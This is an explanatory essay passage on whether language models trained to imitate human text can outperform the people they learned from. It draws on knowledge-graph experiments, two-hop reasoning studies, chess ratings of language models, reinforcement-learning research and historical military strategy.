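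Suppose a lawyer is right 90% of the time on law and 50% on cryptography, and a cryptographer is the reverse. If the questions are split evenly between the two subjects, each expert is right 70% of the time. The table shows how an imitator does at a temperature of 1.

| Share of answers written by the specialist in that subject | Value of the formula | Imitator is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.24 | 82% |
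| 50% | 0 | 70% |
| 20% | −0.24 | 58% |

In the first row, the imitator beats both people by 12 points even though the temperature is not lowered. In the second row, it only matches them overall and does much worse than the lawyer on legal questions. Cunningham reaches a similar conclusion from his model, in which an imitator does worse when people write outside their expertise.

A positive value doesn't guarantee that the imitator will outperform both demonstrators. For that, the answers $b$ supplied must be better on average than $a$'s would have been, and the answers $a$ supplied must be better on average than $b$'s would have been. The formula adds these two margins, so a large surplus in one can outweigh a shortfall in the other. If the lawyer were right 90% of the time on law and 80% on cryptography, and the cryptographer 50% and 84%, the formula would give +0.13 when each wrote 80%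 of the answers in their own field. But the imitator would be right 83% of the time, compared with 85% for the lawyer.

Selection can also overcome an error that several players share, which an equal vote cannot. In the earlier example of ten chess specialists, three players with the same bad habit outvoted the one who understood the position. If that specialist had supplied more than a quarter of the recorded moves in such positions, instead of a tenth, the right move would have been the most common.

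### An invented world of facts

To test these ideas, the researchers built a knowledge graph, a network of entities connected by facts. It has about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts of 39 kinds. They copied its structure from real data and had a language model invent new names, so that no existing model could already know the facts. One fact, for example, is that Glimmerhold died in a place called Galadron Abyss. Each simulated expert had its own copy of the graph, with some facts replaced by false ones, and wrote paragraphs based on it. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs and then had it complete sentences about the facts.

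The first experiment tested denoising alone. Each expert was equally reliable on every subject, and their errors were independent. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model was right more than 80% of the time when it gave its most likely answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the share of facts that each expert knew.

For the selection experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and made each expert more reliable on some than on others. Overall, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the graph. If an expert was right about a share $s$ of a cluster, the chance that they would write down any particular fact from it was

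$$p=\alpha s+(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ controls how closely experts keep to their own subjects. At $\alpha=1$, an expert writes down 90% of the facts in a cluster they know 90% of, and 5% in one they know 5% of. At $\alpha=0.8$, the lowest value in the experiment, these figures are 92% and 24%. Accuracy rose with $\alpha$. With enough experts, it came close to 100%, even when each expert knew only 1% of the graph.

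The experiment is easier than the problem it represents. The researchers present selection as the solution to misconceptions that most non-experts share, but they drew each simulated expert's errors separately. The model also appears to have given its most likely answer, as in the denoising experiment, so some of its success may come from denoising. The researchers also didn't test values of $\alpha$ below 0.8, where experts write more often about subjects they don't understand.

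### Questions that need two experts

Suppose one expert knows who wrote a film and another knows which awards that writer won. Neither alone can say which awards the film's writer won. This is a two-hop question because answering it requires identifying the writer and then the writer's awards. The researchers call answering such questions skill generalization.

This experiment used a larger model, with a billion parameters, and gave each expert one cluster of facts and no false beliefs. The training data consisted of 6 million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 sentences that each combined two facts known to the same expert, to show the model what a two-hop question looks like. The test contained about 65,000 questions that required facts from two different experts.

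The model knew nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of the test questions correctly. Always giving the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20%. Stating the single facts in more varied language raised the model's score to 37%, while rephrasing the two-hop sentences made no difference. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, such as the screenwriter's name, it scored over 60%. The researchers point out that this turns the problem back into selection, because each step is now a fact that some expert knew.

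They also suggest when a model should learn to combine facts. It could store every two-hop fact separately, or store only the single facts and look up two in a row. If training favors the simpler solution, the model should start combining facts once the two-hop examples outnumber the single facts by enough to make up for the added complexity of the second lookup. The experiment had 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, so by this reasoning the model should have switched unless the second lookup added a lot of complexity. But accuracy rose gradually with the number of examples and was still low at the end. More examples can be added only up to a point, because each expert knows a limited number of facts that connect.

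The facts in these experiments are also simple. Each connects one name to another and is either true or false, while much expert knowledge concerns when a rule applies and when to break it. The simulated experts don't copy one another, argue or change their minds. The researchers note that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", which means learning skills that can't be traced to what the demonstrators knew.

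### Do real language models combine scattered facts?

This is hard to test with ordinary knowledge, because somebody may already have written the combined answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this by inventing people and cities. They taught four language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, that Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate document, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The training data also included solved two-hop questions about 450 other sets of facts.

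The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They usually named the birthplace of Russ's spouse correctly when they could write out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

In easier conditions, one of the models, Llama 3 8B, could sometimes combine two facts if they had appeared in the same training document or if both were in the prompt. It could also sometimes combine a new fact with an old one. For example, after learning that an invented person's favorite programming language was Scala, it might name the creator of that person's favorite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It could recall more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so combining them perfectly would have given a score of around 64%.

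The models did worst when the two facts were in different documents. This matters for models that learn from many authors, because two facts known only to different people will usually be in different documents.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the models store the linking fact in the wrong form. Training teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an answer, but to find Hay's birthplace, it has to use Hay as the start of another lookup. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides evidence for this. Shi taught models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a false fact, such as a new country of citizenship for a person, and asked who was head of state of that person's country. The models combined two facts from their original training slightly more than half of the time, but combined the new fact with an old one only about 30% of the time. Many of their wrong answers were the linking fact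 itself, such as "Japan".

Shi then replaced the models' internal numbers at the words referring to the person's country with those the original model produces when it reads the new country's name. In one model, this alone raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions to about 54%, from between 21% and 28% depending on the training method. A new method that trains models to produce those numbers directly reached 62% to 71% on the main test. The models could evidently do the second lookup, but ordinary training had not produced the internal numbers it needed. However, the models already knew every linking entity, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work when both facts are new.

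Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found a stricter limit in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the training text also contained combined, or two-hop, facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The best models correctly answered 76% to 78% of two-hop questions about these people, even when the questions were left out of their later question-and-answer training. For people who appeared only in separate biographies, no model scored above 2%, although some knew at least 97% of the single facts.

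These models apparently learned to combine facts about particular people without learning a general method. Even the higher scores may partly reflect memory, because the training text included combined facts about the same people. The results don't necessarily contradict the 34% in the knowledge-graph experiment, where many of the test entities may also have appeared in two-hop training sentences. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long documents that happen to mention related facts could provide the missing practice in combining them.

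*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise reports that models combine facts reliably when the second fact follows the pattern of their training and always fail when it doesn't. Unlike Shi, it traces the failure to the network's later layers, which have mostly learned to turn facts into answers and can't reason further with them. The early layers identify the linking entity correctly. Training a model to reuse the same internal steps improved its results substantially.

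Longer chains are even harder. Karmim and colleagues' models never got more than 2% of three-step questions right. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports success with up to four steps, but the number of training examples had to grow exponentially with the number of steps. If each extra step required ten times as many examples, a five-step chain would need a thousand times as many as a two-step one.

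A model can fail to combine facts even when they are in its prompt, so storage isn't the only problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each prompt had seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question that required following one of these links. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, though the largest showed the first signs of doing so. Llama 3 8B had some success with facts in its prompt, so more or different training may help.

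In all of these failures, the models answered without writing out intermediate steps. Many current systems do write them out, which makes combining two known facts much easier. But the test questions also specify which facts to connect, whereas a person trying to discover something new has to work that out. The 54,500 facts in the invented world form about 1.5 billion pairs, very few of which would be interesting.

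### Many weak clues

Language models have done better at combining partial clues to the same hidden fact from many documents. For example, the distances from an unnamed city to several known cities can identify it, though one distance alone can't. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) studied whether language models can make such inferences. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), the models in that study could work out a hidden concept and use it in new tasks, even when no single training example was enough to determine it.

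This may be easier than answering a two-hop question because the clues all concern the same hidden fact. Each clue can slightly adjust the model's internal representation of that fact, and the adjustments add up during ordinary training. A two-hop question requires the model to finish one lookup before it can start the next.

Models can also use scattered evidence to learn which sources are reliable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which the training data contained claims from reliable and unreliable sources, along with examples that agreed with the reliable ones and contradicted the others. The models absorbed more of what the reliable sources claimed. This kind of selection for skill doesn't require experts to write more than everyone else. An obscure author whose predictions kept coming true could in principle influence a model more than a prolific one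 who was usually wrong, as long as the training text also showed how the predictions turned out.

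## Do language models trained on text outplay the people they learned from?

In the invented world of facts, the researchers knew what each expert knew, so they could tell when a model had surpassed the experts. This is rarely possible with real text, but chess is an exception. The web contains millions of games written out move by move, along with opening manuals, commentary and forum arguments, by people ranging from beginners to world champions. A language model that learns to predict this text learns, among other things, to imitate chess players, and we can compare its play with theirs.

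### An accidental chess player

In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model with some extra training in following instructions. Carlini (2023) pointed out in *Playing chess with large language models* that until the week of its release, every machine-learning model that was good at chess had been designed to play games. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct only continued text, so users gave it the record of an unfinished game and it wrote the next move.

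Ruoss and colleagues rated GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1755 against bots and found that it solved 66.5% of their chess puzzles. AlphaZero's network solved 56.1% when it played its most probable move. An online ranking, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, rates GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct lower, at 1643 after 118 games, with a 95% confidence interval from 1545 to 1741. By either estimate, the model plays somewhat better than the average Lichess member.

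Whether GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct outplayed its demonstrators depends on whose games it learned from, which OpenAI has not disclosed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, mentions that the game records in the training text for GPT-4, released six months earlier, came only from players rated 1800 or higher. If OpenAI used the same filter for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the model was probably weaker than every player it learned from. The Go networks and the top Maia bot also finished below the strong players they imitated.

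The ordinary chat version, GPT-3.5-turbo, is rated −500 in the same ranking, while a program that plays random legal moves is rated 400. The scale has no lower limit, and a model forfeits the game if it gives an illegal move twice in a row. Only 48% of the chat version's first attempts at a move were legal, compared with 99.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

The format of the request may explain part of this gap. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, describes tests by the blogger Dynomight, who concluded that models play much worse when the game is presented as a chat conversation. GPT-4o, a chat model, played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct after Dynomight added a few examples to the prompt and had it repeat all the earlier moves before giving its own. Repeating the moves gives the model a game record to continue, which is how it learned chess.

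### How well do current models play?

In August 2025, Google's data science platform, Kaggle, held a chess tournament for eight language models, which OpenAI's o3 won. Chessdom reports that Kaggle also ranked the models on more than 40 games per pairing, with text-only input and no tools. The Spectator's chess columnist thought the play was woeful, although most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification. In September, *ChessArena* (2025) reported that no language model in its tests had beaten Maia 1100, which imitates weak club-level players, and that some had lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random.

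In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The models could ask to see the board and a list of legal moves. Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, won 45.4% of their games on average, while the others won 0.7%. The non-reasoning models rarely lost by checkmate, but they lost 72% of their games because they failed to follow instructions, for example by not producing a valid move in the allowed number of attempts.

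This test was also hard for imitators because it did not give them the earlier moves of the game, which a model trained on game records is trained to continue. Even o3, at its low reasoning setting, reached a rating of only about 758 on Chess.com's scale, where the average user has about 611.

Models have improved quickly since then. In February 2026, Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess ranking, and attributed their lead to pattern recognition. By mid-November 2026, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* listed ten language models above Maia 1900's rating of 1816.

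| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium reasoning) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (medium reasoning) | 2037 | 1923–2152 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high reasoning) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Maia 1900 | 1816 | fixed | 262 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| Maia 1100 | 1628 | fixed | 537 |

The ranking's rough conversion to FIDE ratings puts these three leading models between about 1760 and 2130, the level of good club players. Grandmasters need a rating of 2500, hundreds of points higher. The best models would therefore beat most people who have posted a game or a comment about chess online, but they would lose to the masters whose games fill the databases.

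These ratings depend heavily on the test. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a different chess leaderboard, which Gemini 3.1 Pro led with a rating of 1869. *ChessBench* (2026), a July paper that names Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, as its author, gives the same model only 1149. Its figures come from a website of the same name, which is unrelated to DeepMind's dataset. The tests treat illegal moves differently and give the models different information, so a rating from one is a poor guide to a rating from another.

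The best models now rarely attempt illegal moves. But a model whose moves are legal 99.5% of the time, about the rate GPT-6 Astra achieves, still has an 18% chance of attempting at least one illegal move in a 40-move game. A person who knows the rules and can see the board seldom does this.

Weaker models play much better with outside help on the rules. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, a program checked each move that a small general-purpose language model proposed and made the model try again if the move was illegal. The share of valid moves rose from 19.3% to 95.3%, and the share of puzzles in which the model found the best move rose from 1.2% to 21.2%. Another group had achieved a comparable gain by training the same kind of model on chess text.

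Queen, the model that can explain its moves and has a reported rating of 2697, also relies on outside help for its strength. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), it contains a network from Leela Chess Zero that is rated 2987 on its own. Without that network, the language model's rating dropped to 514 and it lost all 32 of its games. A language model's architecture does allow strong play, since *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimates a rating of 2630 for a Llama model trained specifically on chess.

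### Positions unlike those in the text

Text about chess covers some positions thousands of times and most positions never. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested how much this matters. They built three sets of 500 positions:

- Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of masters' games.
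- Unusual positions came from ten random legal moves by each side.
- Scrambled positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The models had to suggest the strongest move. Stockfish then measured, in centipawns, how much each move worsened the position, up to a maximum of 1,000. Illegal moves also counted as 1,000. The table gives results for two models at their lowest reasoning settings.

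| | Familiar | Unusual | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence that the models have not learned to apply the rules generally. The rules are the same in every position, and the training text must have explained them many times. The quality of legal moves also fell. In familiar positions, GPT-5 at minimal reasoning lost about a quarter as much as a random legal move, but in scrambled positions its legal moves were no better than random.

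The decline in move quality is harder to interpret because scrambled positions are also more difficult. Leela Chess Zero, which learned from self-play and used search here, lost 4 centipawns per move in familiar positions and 54 in scrambled ones, about 14 times as much. GPT-5's loss at minimal reasoning grew about 16-fold, so the ratio alone can't show that it was relying on memory. Leela made no illegal moves, but engines are programmed to consider only legal ones.

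GPT-5 played much better when it reasoned for longer. With moderate reasoning, its average loss in scrambled positions fell from about 850 to 299, which is still equivalent to losing a knight or bishop with each move. It wrote about 17,000 tokens per move in scrambled positions, compared with 3,400 in familiar ones. Because the relative improvement was smaller in scrambled positions (65%) than in familiar ones (77%), Pleiss and colleagues infer that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorized. This seems too strong, since the model removed almost two thirds of its losses in positions that no player would reach, which would be difficult to do by recall alone.

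### What does later training add?

Developers train current language models in several stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of text that people wrote. This is behavioural cloning on a very large scale, and the result is called a base model. Developers then train the base model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems. The model writes many attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

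This last stage is closer to AlphaGo's self-play than to imitation, because the model learns from whether it succeeded. It also teaches the model to reason at length before it answers, which lets it try out moves and reject them, much as search does. If a model trained this way outplays the players it learned from, that doesn't show that imitation was responsible.

*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* lists several models both with and without reasoning.

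| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning, or minimal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1866 | 328 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1430 | 487 |
| GPT-5 | 1085 | 220 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1072 | 645 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1010 | 175 |

Reasoning adds about 400 to 1,500 points in these cases, but more reasoning does not always help. GPT-5.5 is rated 523 at its low reasoning setting and 501 at its highest.

The right-hand column doesn't measure pure imitation either, because these models went through all the later training and skipped only the reasoning. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, from 2023, is still the best model that doesn't reason, about 1,000 points above GPT-5.2. Newer models' immediate moves may be so much worse because later training made it harder for them to use what they learned from game records, or because their training text included fewer games. These ratings therefore don't show the limit of what imitation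 can achieve in chess.

A fairer test compares a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports such a test by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model without first showing it human examples of reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high school students, the model's accuracy with one attempt per question rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Voting, which takes the model's most common answer to each question, raised this further to 86.7%.

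Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only draws out ability the base model already had. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts was large enough, often dozens or hundreds.

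To see how this can happen, suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt. Its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem, while its trained version has a 90% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 5% of the problems and the trained one 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves 99% and the trained one 50%. Training has made the model far more useful, but the model can no longer solve half of the problems.

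Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some puzzles that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. Yue's test is also weak when answers are short numbers, because a model with hundreds of attempts can sometimes give the right one after faulty reasoning.

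The difference between adding ability and drawing it out may be one of degree. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result then has the same form as the earlier compromise between imitation and search:

$$\pi(y)\propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the starting model's probability for an answer $y$, $r(y)$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. If the starting model's total probability for the correct answers was one in a thousand, the trained model's is 96%. If it was one in a billion, correct answers remain almost impossible, and the model would be very unlikely to produce one during training.

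Unlike lowering the temperature, reinforcement learning can make a correct answer more likely even when 999 out of 1,000 attempts missed it, because the checker identifies which answers are right. If Yue and colleagues are correct, the base models had already learned much of the necessary skill by imitating human text, but they seldom used it when they were just continuing text.

### Predicting people may be harder than being one

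In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, makes a theoretical argument that human ability does not limit what a model can learn by predicting text. He says that predicting all the text on the internet would take more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it has.

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, then the two primes. A person can write a line by choosing 101 and 103 and multiplying them. A model that reads the list from left to right gets 10,403 first and has to work out which primes produced it. With large primes, no person or computer can do this in a reasonable time, although a computer can write the line in a fraction of a second.

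Ordinary text has the same feature in a milder form. Scientists write up their results after running the experiment, but a model reading the paper has to predict them from the description of the method. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the example of a detective novel that ends with the murderer's name, which the author knew all along but the model has to infer from the clues. In both cases the writer had information that the model lacks, and the model can make up for this only by understanding more.

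Such understanding lowers the training loss. Suppose that 30% of new drugs succeed in their trials, and a model reads descriptions of these trials up to the sentence that gives the outcome. If it can't tell good drugs from bad ones, it does best by assigning success a 30% probability each time, for an average loss of 0.61. If it could assign 90% to one outcome in each trial and be right 90% of the time, its loss would fall to 0.33. Nothing in the training stops the loss from falling further once the model predicts better than doctors do.

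The same applies to human errors. Yudkowsky observes that predicting exactly which mistake a person will make requires understanding both the person and the problem, while making the mistake takes no special insight. Maia is a modest example, since it often predicts the exact move that leaves a player's queen open to capture.

However, a model trained on a task that rewards skill beyond human ability may still never reach human ability. Yudkowsky accepts that language models won't learn to factor very large numbers, and training would also reward them very little for doing so. Suppose one token in a million depends on factoring, and a model that could factor would reduce its loss by 10 on each such token. Its average loss would fall by 0.00001. If its average loss on ordinary words were 2, predicting them 1% better would reduce that loss by 0.02, which is 2,000 times as much. A network of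 limited size will therefore learn grammar, common facts and familiar styles long before it learns rare and difficult skills.

Others accept Yudkowsky's conclusion but reject his claim that the task these models train on is harder than being a human. They reply that people also face a prediction task with no upper limit, because brains constantly predict sensory input and the world is too complicated to predict perfectly. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar point against people who dismiss language models as mere predictors, arguing that they confuse the task that shaped a system with how the system works inside. If that is a confusion, then a demanding training task is also weaker evidence that the resulting system is superhuman.

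A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objects that "GPT" can mean two things. The commenter prefers to call one of them a "simulator", a term that the pseudonymous writer Janus uses for models that learn to predict a set of data. Such a model can generate whole conversations or games like those in the data by predicting one step at a time. On this view, being able to predict every kind of writer doesn't make the model think like the best of them, and the text it produces depends on which writer the prompt calls for.

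### Can a predictor know more than it shows?

This makes a predictor's extra information hard to use. A model that could predict a player's blunders perfectly would reproduce them whenever someone asked it to continue that player's game, even though it had the information to identify them as bad moves.

Chess models do contain such hidden knowledge. After Jiao and colleagues retrained only Maia-2's last layer, the model found most of the good moves it had missed while imitating weak players. Anecdotally, an early user of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct noticed that after the model blundered against Stockfish, it could predict the move Stockfish would use to exploit the mistake. The user suggested that even a tiny amount of search might therefore raise the model's rating above 2000.

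A user can try to reach this knowledge by describing a better writer. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that predicting the next token could surpass human performance. He suggested asking a sufficiently capable model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. Even if no such person has existed, the model may be able to extrapolate from how less insightful and wise people behave.

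Earlier experiments give this idea only limited support. Asking the 2014 Go network for a higher rank, or Decision Transformer for a record score, improved play only modestly. The training data contain no examples by the imaginary person, so training can't correct the model if it extrapolates badly. The model may also have learned how people write when they want to seem wise, which is different from learning to be right.

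A checker is more dependable than a description because it can reject a wrong answer however impressive it sounds. This may be why reinforcement learning improved models so much in mathematics, where programs can verify the final answers. Checking doesn't help where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, and a model's superior knowledge could then remain hidden even from the people who trained it.

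### Does surpassing people require experience?

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data will not be enough. They expect most progress to come from agents that act, observe the consequences and learn from them. They don't think a system can reach new theorems, technologies or scientific discoveries by learning from human data alone, because these are by definition missing from it.

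Silver and Sutton illustrate this with the history of physics. A system trained to imitate human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each view by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their ideas. Their main example of an alternative to imitation is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated around 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

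Their argument concerns going beyond what humanity knows, which is harder than beating every demonstrator. ChessFormer 1000 beat all its demonstrators without playing any games in training. Even AlphaProof began by learning from people. A record can also contain evidence that nobody has used. If one scientist publishes a measurement and another publishes a theory that it contradicts, a reader of both could make a discovery without running an experiment. Current language models rarely combine separate facts this way unless they reason step by step, so for now this reply describes a possibility more than a demonstrated result.

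Silver and Sutton also see a limit in training that relies on human judgment. If people rate a proposed action without observing its results, a system can't learn a better strategy that the raters fail to appreciate. This objection is serious for plans and predictions, whose merits may become clear only later. It matters less where people can recognize quality they can't produce, as with the summaries Cunningham discusses.

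In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik distinguish learning what other people know from finding out what is true about the world. They see language models as a technology for learning what others know, like writing, printing and libraries, while young children constantly find out what is true by exploring and testing their guesses.

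In one experiment, participants had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The options included a ruler, the object most closely associated with a compass, which doesn't help, and a teapot, which seems an odd choice but has a round base that can be traced. Children and adults usually picked the useful object. The language models did well when asked which objects belong together, but were worse than people at finding the new use.

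The test used models from early 2023, and the paper's title says that children can do what models cannot "(yet)". Newer models would probably do better, though much of their training goes beyond imitation, and their training text may include the experiment itself. The test also used problems that are easy for people, so it is better evidence of the weaknesses of early language models than of a permanent limit on learning from text.

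Predicting what people wrote also comes closer to predicting what is true when the text reports what happened. For centuries, medical manuals recommended bleeding for many diseases, and a model that predicts those manuals has to repeat the advice. But in 1835 the French physician Pierre Louis published counts of how patients with pneumonia fared after being bled early or late, and found much less benefit than doctors expected. To predict his tables, a model has to produce results that contradict the manuals. The same training therefore rewards it for repeating a false belief in one document and for predicting accurate results in another. If a user asks for treatment in the style of an eighteenth-century physician, the model will probably recommend bleeding, even if it has learned Louis's results.

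## Could a text-trained system surpass the strategists of history?

Pierre Louis could count how many of his patients recovered. Nobody has tables like his for sieges, ultimatums or peace talks, but people have written about such decisions for more than two thousand years, and language models train on much of that writing.

The best argument that a model could surpass the great strategists is that it might avoid their lapses. In the spring of 1862, the Confederate general Stonewall Jackson outmaneuvered three Union armies in Virginia's Shenandoah Valley. On June 30, after days of marching with little sleep, he kept his troops idle within earshot of a battle they were supposed to join. Historians usually blame exhaustion. Other commanders have failed because of illness, anger, bad maps or a feud with a subordinate. If such lapses differ from one commander to the next, a model that always makes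 the typical choice could be more reliable than any of them, much as formulas that copied psychologists' judgments outperformed the psychologists themselves.

Writing about war, like commentary on chess games, adds results, hindsight and theories to the record of decisions. The Athenian general Thucydides arrived too late to save the city of Amphipolis in 424 BC and went into exile for it. He then wrote a history of the war that military colleges still assign. A model trained on his book learns from his analysis of the war, which a record of his decisions alone would not contain.

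No commander has studied more than a small part of the literature on strategy. A model could draw on admirals' writing to plan a blockade and on negotiators' writing to work out a treaty.

Chess largely met the conditions this argument needs. Strategy may not.

### How many cases does a vote need?

Suppose leaders facing a certain kind of decision have three options. Each leader independently picks the best one with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.3. A model that has seen ten such decisions takes the most common choice, breaking ties at random.

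The best option gets six or more of the ten votes 17% of the time, and then it always wins. It gets exactly five votes 20% of the time, and then it nearly always wins. It gets four votes 25% of the time, but then it wins only 55% of the time, because another option may have four or more. With three votes or fewer it can't win. Altogether, the model finds the best option 49.8% of the time, compared with 40% for a single leader, but it is still wrong about half the time.

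With more cases, the best option's expected lead grows faster than its random variation. In 100 cases, the best option leads each rival by 10 votes on average, and that lead typically varies by about 8, so the model finds the best option roughly four times in five. In 1,000 cases, the lead averages 100 votes and typically varies by 26, so the model almost always finds it.

The Correlates of War project, whose list of wars political scientists commonly use, counts 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. Each war involved many decisions, but only some resemble one another. There may be a few dozen well-documented cases of a government deciding whether to attack before its rival finished rearming.

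A model can pool cases that differ in detail, as chess networks seem to do with positions that occur only once. But a knight moves the same way in every chess game, while railways, radio and aircraft changed what armies could do. A network that groups river crossings together might learn something useful about surprise from a medieval crossing, but also learn the wrong lesson about how long a modern army takes to bring up supplies.

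The theory fits smaller decisions better. Officers have posted sentries, placed reserves and drafted diplomatic notes many thousands of times, often under similar conditions. A model could plausibly become more consistent than any individual at this work long before it could judge whether to start a war.

### Errors that a whole profession shares

The example also assumed that leaders choose independently. Suppose instead that ten teachers each trained 100 officers, who always do what their teacher would have done. The record now contains 1,000 decisions but only ten independent votes. If the teachers pick the best option 40% of the time, the model again finds it about half the time, and the size of the record makes the result look more certain than it is.

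Armies deliberately create this kind of dependence by teaching a common doctrine so that units can predict what their neighbors will do. This is useful in battle, but the shared doctrine also leads units to make similar errors.

The opening of the First World War is a well-documented case. Four general staffs had planned on quick offensive victories, and none of them succeeded. French regulations of 1913 declared that the army recognized no law but the offensive. In August 1914, French infantry attacked in the open against machine guns and modern artillery, and about 27,000 French soldiers died on August 22 alone. Austria-Hungary's attack in Galicia and Russia's in East Prussia both ended in disaster. The German advance through Belgium went further but stopped at the Marne.

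These officers had recent evidence from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, which European armies had sent observers to watch. Trenches and machine guns caused heavy losses, but Japanese infantry eventually took many of the trenches and Japan won, so many observers concluded that soldiers with enough spirit could still break through. Adding battle results to the record therefore did not correct the shared belief, because the winners had held it too.

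One of the clearest warnings about how the First World War would be fought came from a civilian, the Polish banker Jan Bloch. In 1898 he published a multivolume study predicting that entrenched soldiers with modern rifles would make frontal attacks ruinous and that a great war would become a long stalemate. If a model had been trained on everything printed about war before 1914, its training data would have included Bloch's work, but also far more manuals, lectures and staff studies that favored attack. Adding more text of that kind would only have made the model more confident in the mistaken case for attack.

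Historians still disagree about how much doctrine was to blame. For example, France also had to attack soon to take pressure off its Russian ally, and better-trained infantry might have lost fewer men. But the errors were clearly not independent mistakes by tired generals.

Later text records the disaster in detail, so a model trained today would not repeat this mistake. But hindsight can replace one shared error with another. After 1918, French doctrine emphasized firepower, prepared positions and carefully controlled advances. In May 1940, German tanks crossed the Meuse at Sedan faster than an army following this doctrine could respond, and France signed an armistice six weeks after the invasion began.

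### Do the people who know most write most?

If knowledgeable people do most of the writing on a subject, the model gives their views more weight. But Cunningham names politically partisan issues, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as areas where the most talkative people may be the least accurate. Much writing about war and statecraft is partisan too, including speeches, propaganda and newspaper columns whose authors had reasons to say something other than what they believed.

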